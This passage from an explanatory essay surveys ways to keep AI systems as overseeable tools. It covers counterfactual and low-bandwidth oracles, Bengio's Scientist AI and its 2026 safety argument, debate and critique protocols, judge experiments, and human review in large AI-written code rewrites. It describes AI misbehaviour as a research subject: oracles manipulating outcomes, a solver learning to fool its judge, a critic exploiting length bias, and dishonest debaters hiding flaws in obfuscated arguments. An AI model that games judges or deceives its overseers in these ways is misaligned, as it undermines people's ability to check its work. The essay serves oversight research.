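The scheme produces training data slowly. If the device hides 1% of answers, users have to ask 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers, and a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score. Hiding half the answers would speed up learning, but users would lose half of what they asked for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids this loss by hiding answers only inside the system's planning model. Users then depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads the answer.

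The scheme also limits what people can ask. "Will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. Users also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could anticipate this and base its answer on the effect of the second's. Plans are especially awkward because nobody can carry out an erased plan, so it has no results to score. People would have to write the plan themselves and ask only how it will turn out.

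Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, restricts the answer to a list of options that people consider safe to read. The oracle's reward may depend on the outcome, but the restriction leaves it very little room to manipulate anyone. For example, it could pick the most promising of 1,024 research projects with a ten-bit answer. People could then fund that project and a randomly chosen one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

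If the designers trust only messages of up to five bits, they can't safely ask two oracles for half the answer each, unless they can check the first half before requesting the second. Otherwise the two halves could combine into a dangerous message. A busy reader can take in a ten-bit answer at once, but it leaves no room for reasons.

### Scientist AI

These designs try to stop a system with dangerous aims from gaining anything by pursuing them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a system that never acquires such aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world to be dangerous. The paper proposes a *Scientist AI* that would be intelligent but have no goals, and would only calculate how probable an answer is.

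It has two main parts. The *world model* generates theories about what causes what and weights each one by how well it explains the data and how briefly it can be stated. Every extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The *inference machine* is a neural network that estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is correct, averaging over the theories by weight.

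The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain a drug's trial results equally well. One implies that the drug will damage the liver in 20% of patients, and the other implies that it never will. A model trained in the ordinary way may settle on the second theory and report no risk. The Scientist AI would report a 10% risk, and doctors would know that they needed more data.

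Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because it is often much easier to describe how something works than to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, which can learn from games generated using those rules. In the same way, the world model would generate artificial examples to train the inference machine. With more computing power, the machine's answers should approach the single correct probability given the data and the starting weights.

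That holds only in the limit. By early 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories about particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading models. Training can also miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter.

The design treats text as evidence. The Scientist AI would record that someone wrote a claim and then infer why they wrote it, which might be that the claim is true or that the writer wanted to sell something. A language model instead learns which words are likely to come next.

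To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users can ask what would happen if the answer had no influence, much as a counterfactual oracle does. But this can fail if the imagined situation contradicts the system's data. The probability of an answer given an impossible premise is zero divided by zero, so training does not constrain the number the system gives, and a hidden preference could determine it. The researchers would therefore have the system reject impossible or extremely improbable premises. They would also give it no memory between questions, so it could not pursue a plan across several answers.

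The Scientist AI could still suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories. People would carry them out, and the results would go into the next round of data. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a *guardrail* that estimates the risk that another AI's proposed action would do harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

They also hope it could help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. Karnofsky had a similar hope in 2013, when he suggested leaving many of the hardest safety problems until better tools existed. Yudkowsky replied that there might be too little time by then.

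### The 2026 safety argument

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop this approach. The most detailed account so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments. In the paper, "disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

The process has three stages. First, software labels every item of training data as either an observed fact or somebody's claim. The statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, for example, would be labelled as something "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025". Next, a predictor learns to estimate probabilities from the labelled data. A component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements that might account for an item, and if the item is a claim, these must include the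 possibility that the claim is true. Finally, a *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the predictor, withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

The central requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, which means that developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of its answers but must never reward or select it because of those effects. They fix the dataset before training starts. If they later observe what an answer led to, they can add that observation to a future model's training data as an ordinary record. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break the rule.

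The researchers illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a line. If the system announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the next move will be to the right, that becomes the true probability. A system with an aim could steer the marker to position 10, without making a wrong forecast, by announcing 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. A consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it announces 75% at −5, it must announce 25% at 5, so it can't push the marker right from both places. The researchers acknowledge that it could still steer towards 0, because that pattern is symmetrical. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it somewhere.

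Their safety argument then runs as follows:

1. The harms in question require many mistakes that fit together. The predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in ways that kept the same harmful course of events going.
2. Among all possible predictors with a given amount of error, very few have errors that line up in this way.
3. Training gives no reward for consequences, so it has no direct reason to favour those few.
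4. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is therefore at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The formula has a short proof, but showing that *R* and *C* are small is difficult, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could show that *R* is not low by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of error, but failing to find them would not prove that *R* is low.

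The researchers' example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. They call the 1% illustrative and note that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence matters a great deal to this estimate, because a network's mistakes often have a common cause. If failing to recognise emotional dependence were enough to produce all 10,000 mistakes, the share would be 1%.

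They expect a shared misunderstanding to conflict with other evidence and so raise the predictor's training error. This is plausible for a danger that appears throughout the data, but less so for a new one. If the data don't contain enough information to recognise a danger, even a perfectly trained predictor will miss it, and that isn't a failure under the theorem.

The argument also does not cover misuse, deliberately manipulated data, systems of several interacting predictors, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. It must also assume that answers that are safe individually are safe together. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 1%, the odds would be 2.7 times as high after all 100.

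### Objections to the design

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a system trained to reduce its errors might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that its training data are already fixed, so influencing the future would not reduce its training error. If several forecasts would make themselves true, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, it could publish the 10% forecast because a run would do more harm. The predictor does not make this choice, but the choice still affects the world, and the people who write the rule are responsible for it.

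A network might also contain information that never appears in its explanations, as present models often do. The 2026 design addresses this by making the explanation part of the calculation. The predictor assigns a probability to each intermediate statement, those probabilities feed into the answer, and training penalises statements that are inconsistent with each other. The researchers accept that information the network can't express in words could stay hidden.

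Another doubt is that, in subjects where nearly all the data are claims, the predictor might learn to treat "this policy reduced crime" as meaning only that people say so. Bengio and colleagues expect that the truth of a claim will help explain what many different sources say, and that the predictor will therefore learn to use it during training. They call this an assumption that developers need to test, for example by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations of a question.

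None of this fully answers Bostrom. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that asking the Scientist AI for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, since a search for plans that satisfy both a difficult request and a safety rule may find loopholes in the rule. They proposed that the guardrail consider many interpretations of the rule and block any plan that a plausible interpretation forbids. But someone still has to specify the harm to avoid, and according to the 2026 paper, a specification able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

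Another objection is that a passive system must perform worse than an active one, because useful work involves running experiments, searching for information and using tools. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold or a person can do these things while the predictor only estimates probabilities. A trained component may even choose which tools to use, as long as its training rewards it for improving the predictions and not for changing the world. This answers the claim that a disinterested predictor can't be part of a capable system. But the whole system may then be an agent, which the safety argument doesn't cover. The paper also doesn't measure how well such a system would perform compared with an ordinary agent.

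LawZero's design is more precise than it was in 2025, but much of it remains to be built. The paper gives only requirements for the data-labelling software. Developers would also have to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model may already have picked up human aims. The researchers suggest adapting an existing model to the labelled data as an early test of whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. They also cite a 2026 experiment, by several of the same people, in which language models recognised certain kinds of noise added to their internal activity. This raises the possibility that models can tell when developers are training them, but the experiment tested existing models, not the new design.

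### The reader of an honest report

Even with an honest predictor, readers could absorb and check only so much. Honesty would help in Yudkowsky's malaria example, because people could ask whether the laboratory code would create another AI and expect a truthful answer. But they would first have to think of the question, or include that danger in the definition of harm. An honest forecast for the town with the slow buses could still leave out the longer walks.

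Explanations help only as far as people have time to follow them. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wanted users to be able to question any part of an explanation in more depth, but they expected the most precise answers to remain generally uninterpretable. They compared the predictor to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a real stream by an intuition that is hard to put into words. An explanation with ten steps, each resting on ten others that each rest on ten more, has 1,000 statements at its lowest level. Checking those statements at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours.

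A good record on everyday forecasts would be little help in judging a 1% chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

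## Using machines to help people check machines

*Assisted checking* means using other AI systems to help a person judge an answer they could not judge alone. For example, nobody has to check all 1,000 statements at the bottom of an explanation if another system can point to the one that is wrong. Researchers usually call this scalable oversight, and most of them want it for training, because developers can reward a model for good answers only if somebody can recognise them. But someone who uses a tool AI and has to approve its long report needs the same kind of help.

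### Summaries of summaries

An early attempt came from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. The method works in layers:

1. A simple program cuts the book into passages short enough for the model.
2. The model summarises each passage, with summaries of earlier passages for context.
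3. The program joins about a dozen of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary remains. Books of several hundred thousand words needed about three layers.

People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries. They judged one step at a time, so they only had to read a passage or a page of joined summaries instead of the whole book. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect from someone who had read the whole book.

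About 5% of the finished summaries matched the quality of human ones. Many others left out important details or missed the broader context. One version's summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* introduced a woman called Laura who had breast cancer, then moved straight on to American policy in the Middle East. The leading models of 2026 can read a whole novel at once, but much larger results are still too long for that.

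A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down through the layers to the original passage, but can't do the same for a fact that was left out. If each layer keeps an important fact 80% of the time, only 51% of such facts survive three layers. A fact's importance may also not be clear from the passage alone. For example, a model summarising one street's timetable in a bus plan thousands of pages long may omit the loss of a stop because it looks minor there.

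### Machine-written critiques

Another approach is to have a second model look for faults. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that it is much easier to confirm a bug that a model has pointed out than to find it. For example, a person who reads ten lines of code a minute would need about 167 hours to read a program of 100,000 lines, but only an hour and 40 minutes to check 20 alleged bugs at five minutes each.

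Critiques help with faults the critic finds. If it finds none, the reader still doesn't know whether the program is sound. A critic can also raise false alarms, especially if its developers reward it for persuading people that something is wrong.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a weaker AI model as the judge. One model learned both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. It earned a reward as solver when the judge accepted a solution, and as critic when the judge rejected one. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

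Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

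In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 150 words or fewer. They thought that a critic would probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers imposed a restriction like this. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment by Elasky and colleagues (2026), in which a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

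### Debate

Critiques can also be wrong, so *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting a second model reply. Two equally capable models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and only one can win. The models follow a single line of argument, so the person sees only the points the models still dispute.

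Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of eight payments: 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 6, 2 and 8. The true total is 40, but Alice claims 41. At each step she has to split the disputed amount into two parts that add up to it, and Bob chooses which part to dispute.

| Step | What Alice claims | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first four payments total 21 and the last four total 20 | The last four |
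| 2 | The fifth and sixth total 9, and the seventh and eighth total 11 | The seventh and eighth |
| 3 | The seventh payment is 3 and the eighth is 8 | The seventh |

The judge looks up the seventh payment, sees that it is 2, and decides for Bob. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong, so Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice had told the truth, every part would have been right and Bob would have lost on the final payment.

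For a million payments, the method takes 20 steps, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The judge does 20 additions and looks up one payment, which might take 20 minutes. Reading all the payments at two seconds each would take 23 days without a break. But the judge has to see the genuine record, so the method fails if Alice can forge the seventh payment.

The same approach works for the forced checkmate in ten moves, whose full plan would take about 20 trillion lines. One model plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game.

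Irving and colleagues expressed this in terms of complexity theory. A judge who can only run a quick check on a proposed proof can settle questions in NP. Hearing a claim and one reply lets the judge settle a larger class of questions, and each further exchange may extend it. If the number of exchanges can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE. So a short debate can settle a question even if a full justification would be too long for anyone to read.

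The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake at the last step. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy. They wrote that debate in practice depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can establish.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debater has to write out the complete argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own calculation was short.

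### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the payments example, Bob can add up each half and see which total is wrong. He may not be able to do this for other questions. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported tests in which people acted as the debaters and argued about physics. The dishonest side could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

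They illustrated it with a number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, without finding them. Alice claims that it has none. She splits her claim into two parts, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but to say which, he would have to make progress on factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again, and by the end the debate has almost certainly reached a small range that contains no factor, so Alice's final statement is true and she wins.

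Barnes and Christiano thought that an honest debater could probably expose this trick. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater chooses a plausible subclaim that would support the answer but has about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong. After doing this several times, the debater can rely on a number of plausible falsehoods.

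Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, all 20 steps look fine, just as they would in a sound argument of the same length. If one debater says the argument is probably sound and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere, the judge has no way to choose between them.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. For example, an expert may be right to be 90% confident because of long experience, but be unable to explain the reasons in steps that a layperson can check.

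### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. A simplified version runs:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
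4. She splits that subclaim, Bob gives new probabilities, and they continue until they reach a statement that a person can judge.

Alice gains when she correctly says whether Bob's probability was too high or too low, and gains more the further off it was. She loses if she picks the wrong direction. In the middle rounds, Bob's error is the gap between his earlier probability and the one his new probabilities imply. In the last round, it is the gap between his earlier probability and the person's judgement.

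Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability. Alice will usually choose a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, he is off by about one point. Obfuscation therefore gains her very little. If Alice is honest, she knows whether each subclaim is true, so she can choose the one Bob has most wrong. The stakes rise each round, so catching a late mistake makes up for her earlier losses.

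The new rules make it harder to defend some true arguments. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true and Bob gives each an independent 90% chance, the conclusion has only a 35% chance, even though each of his estimates is close to correct. The honest side is therefore sure to win only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with factor ρ if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρε.

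For example, suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. The majority would disappear only if at least two of the eight were wrong. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of this is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together, so ρ is 4. If every step in a chain has to be right, and each has the same 1% chance of being wrong, the risk can reach 12% for twelve steps and 100% for 100 steps.

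Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, provided it can answer its own subclaims. They also proved that an honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low average score, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, which is cautious but would rule out many correct proofs. They suggest giving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for the rest.

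The approach has considerable drawbacks. Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound on Bob's work by about eight, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With a ρ of 4 and ten rounds, that is about a million debates. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so developers would have to find him by ordinary training. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions rather than for each one.

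The original 2025 version had an error in its main theorem, which depended on how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the new version appeared in July 2026.

Even a sound debate protocol would be only part of a safety argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four things developers would have to show: that the system has become good at debate, that this skill makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The last condition rules out relying on debate alone for a single irreversible decision, such as whether to run the code in Yudkowsky's malaria example.

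### Experiments with judges

The largest recent test with people is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Its five experiments had 507 human judges in total, none of them experts in the subjects. They chose between two statements on a little-known topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, each person then read one debate of up to 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, whether right or wrong, and the judge can question the model.

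| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Several people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| One person, tested on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |

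Debate clearly helped human judges, while advice from one side did not. But a single judge who had read a debate was still not much more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, though that result could easily be due to chance. Most AI judges gained little or nothing from debate, which is a problem for developers who want models to do most of the judging.

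Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to choose between two suspects in detective stories. Two models argued from the same facts, and in most of the debates one side used jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or another style meant to exploit a bias. On average, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers had kept only manipulations that also swayed at least one AI judge, so any manipulation in ordinary debates may be weaker.

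Speaking order, which the researchers hadn't set out to test, had a larger effect. People chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side arguing for that answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Those whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to focus on such evidence might help, but careful readers may simply be more likely to mention it.

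It is also hard to help a judge who already has a good answer from a machine. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, describes the problem as helping people who know that an AI system is usually but not always right. The doctors and radiologists followed wrong advice under these conditions.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Engels and colleagues, who compared several ways for a weaker model to oversee a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the stronger model improved. Nobody has yet tested any of these methods on a system whose plans are far beyond human experts.

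### Whether checking is easier than finding

All these methods rely on people finding it easier to judge an answer, or a dispute about one, than to find the answer themselves. But Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no AGI output that people can check would be enough to save the world. He had in mind a plan that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys it. He reasoned that a plan people couldn't have made themselves depends on things they don't know, so they can't work out all its results.

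Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. In a 2021 conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him about a system that did only mathematics. Yudkowsky answered that if proving theorems could somehow save the world, and nobody had to understand the proofs, that would immediately become the obvious line of research. AI systems have since proved famous theorems in a form that a simple program can check, but none of those proofs helps save the world.

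Paul Christiano, who co-invented debate, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky's claim was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in almost every field of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation". For example, a company that can't design a better computer chip can still run programs on one and measure its speed.

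John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this intuition comes from problems people have selected because they are easy to check. His counterexample was that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

A reply under the post objected that a customer doesn't have to accept every possible program and can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. The answer was that this doesn't work against an opponent who is looking for programs that seem fine but aren't. The defender of checking then argued for critiques and debate, on the grounds that it is very hard to tell whether software has a security hole but usually easy to confirm one that somebody else has found. If a reader doesn't understand the explanation, the critic can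 prove the hole exists by breaking in.

Another participant pointed out that confirming flaws, however many, doesn't show that none are left. This matters more for a plan that people can carry out only once than for software that its owners can repair after an attack.

Wentworth raised a different objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He wrote that if he investigated most of the things in his house, from the keyboard to the fridge, he would find faults that made his life worse and were worth paying to avoid. He bought them anyway because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expected the same problem when people hand safety research to AI systems. One commenter answered that shoppers don't need the best possible fridge, only one that improves their lives, and that specialisation gives people far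 more than they could make for themselves.

Christiano's examples support the claim that checking a plan often takes less work than finding it, but a tool's users need the checking to be little enough work for them to do. If checking a plan takes a hundredth of the work of finding it, and finding it would take people 100,000 years, checking it would still take them 1,000 years. Debate is meant to reduce that fraction enormously, as in the example of the million payments. Even if debate achieves this, Wentworth's objection applies, because a judge who doesn't know what matters in a fridge may not recognise the winning argument about one.

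### More reading for machines and less for people

Assisted checking eases the reporting bottleneck by letting people judge results that they could never read in full. It could also help them catch omissions. If the town's bus plan left out the longer walks to the hospital, a rival debater would have a reason to mention them, since passengers would care, whereas nobody has that reason when one system writes the summary.

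But people would have to trust more machines. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, the same model played both sides. More copies of one critic add little protection if they all miss the same faults. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict people's verdicts and judge most of the debates. People judging the rest would read very little of any report and would have to trust that the debaters had led them to its weakest point.

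## How much performance is lost by waiting for a human decision

Even with good help from critics and debaters, a person has to read something and make a decision while the system waits. The person may also turn a good answer into a worse one, and a system that never acts may learn less than one that does.

### A slow step in a fast process

Under Amdahl's law, if a step takes a share *p* of a job's total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Removing a step that takes 10% of the time makes the job only about 11% faster. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies this to human supervision. As the machine's part of the work gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the total time, so users gain more by removing the person.

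Suppose a job requires 100 decisions, one after another, and each takes one minute of computing and ten minutes of human review. The table gives the total time at that computing speed and at ten times that speed.

| Computing time per decision | Sign-off on every decision | Sign-off on batches of 20 | No sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,100 minutes | 150 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 6 seconds | 1,010 minutes | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |

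On the slower computer, a tool whose user reviews every decision takes 11 times as long as an agent. On the faster computer, it takes 101 times as long, because the upgrade makes the agent ten times faster but reduces the total time with the tool by only 8%.

Reviewing in batches of 20 cuts those factors to 1.5 and 6. But the table is based on ten minutes of review per batch, or 30 seconds per decision. If the reviewer still spends ten minutes on each decision, batching saves no time. The system may also make up to 19 more decisions that depend on a bad one before anyone sees it.

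Extra reviewers help when the decisions don't depend on each other. Ten people working in parallel could review all 100 in under two hours, at the cost of ten salaries. They can't divide up a negotiation this way, because each offer depends on the reply to the last one. No number of reviewers can keep up with a trading program that acts within microseconds.

Human review slowed a small software project by close to the factor of 11. Danjou's *i shipped rust i cant write rust* describes moving a command-line program from Python to Rust. Generating the code would have taken a few days, or perhaps only one. Reviewing it in pieces of a few hundred lines stretched the work to about three weeks. If that means 15 working days, the project took five times as long as it would have with three days of generation alone, or 15 times as long as with one.

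### How much of the code people read

Several much larger rewrites in 2026 went faster because people didn't read most of the new code. Bun, a program that runs and tests JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated it into Rust in 11 days. The finished change added just over a million lines. Someone reading ten lines a minute around the clock for those 11 days would have read 16% of them.

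Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. He spent most of the 11 days monitoring the process, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. Sumner also relied on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks on each operating system. He merged the new version only after it passed them all, and he treated merging and releasing it as separate decisions.

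The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig always runs the instructions inside a certain kind of check, while Rust deletes them from the version that users receive. One of those instructions kept web pages up to date during development, so that feature worked in the developers' own copy but broke for some users. Such faults are hard to find by reading the two versions side by side, so a longer human review might not have caught many of them.

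Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do this by hand. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but others can examine the code and the tests. Speed also made the job smaller. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a traditional rewrite estimated at nine months may still need another six when that time is up, because other developers have been adding features to the old program.

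GitHub moved more slowly when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Stephen Toub, who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of Toub's time, and that he thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

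InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub's developers divided the work into 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting. The pull requests averaged at least 6,250 lines, which would take more than ten hours to read at ten lines a minute. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but one heading in Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) reads "No Human Read All 800,000 Lines of Rust".

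On 21 October, nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, according to *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026). If they had spent eight hours doing nothing but reviewing, they would have had about three and a half minutes for each request. Machines examined every change, while the engineers concentrated on higher-risk changes and on cases where the automated checks or the machine reviewers disagreed.

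The developer who translated part of the Ladybird web browser directed the AI more closely, using hundreds of small prompts and deciding what to translate and what the result should look like (quoted in Willison, 2026). This produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, or 1,800 a day, compared with about 92,000 a day for Bun. Human direction explains only part of the gap, since Sumner also had a newer model and ran far more copies at once. The Ladybird developer still finished in two weeks what would have taken months by hand.

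Uber kept human review by giving each reviewer little to check. Its system removed more than a million lines of code that served 16,000 outdated feature switches, and the team responsible for each piece of code reviewed the change, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). That is about 60 lines per switch, divided among many teams. Reviewers can also affect what gets merged. In a ten-month experiment on .NET, software that many applications depend on, Microsoft merged 535 of a coding agent's 878 pull requests. Some of the others may have been unfinished, but the reviewers clearly did not approve everything they received.

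Rewriting existing software is unusually easy to check, because the old program defines what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex points out that this definition is imperfect, since agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down, and that a new product has no such definition at all. Turner (2026), in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, describes a typical division of labour in which a scientist approves one plan at the start. Claude then writes the new program, compares its results with the old one's on the same inputs, and plants deliberate errors to see whether the tests catch them. The scientist's decision covers a very large batch of work, and tests check the code in place of a human reader. A government adopting a new tax can't check it this way, because it has no old version that gives the right answers.

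### Whether the person improves the answer

The delay would matter less if people reliably improved the decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with an AI system against whichever did better alone, the people or the system. It measured the difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

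| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the system | +0.46 |
| The same, where the system was better than people | −0.54 |

The systems helped people considerably, but on average a person and a system together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse in tasks that involved choosing between given options, such as spotting fake reviews. They tended to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, but few experiments covered those and the gain could have been due to chance. Most of the systems were also much weaker than current ones. The pattern in the last two rows matters most for tool AI, because its supporters want to use it for problems where the system is better than its users.

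A user who is less accurate than an AI system can make the results worse by overruling it. Suppose the system answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the user overrules 20 answers at random. On average, the user corrects two mistakes and spoils 18 right answers, which leaves 74 correct. To break even, half of the overruled answers must be wrong, which is five times the system's overall error rate. If the system is right 99% of the time, half is 50 times the error rate.

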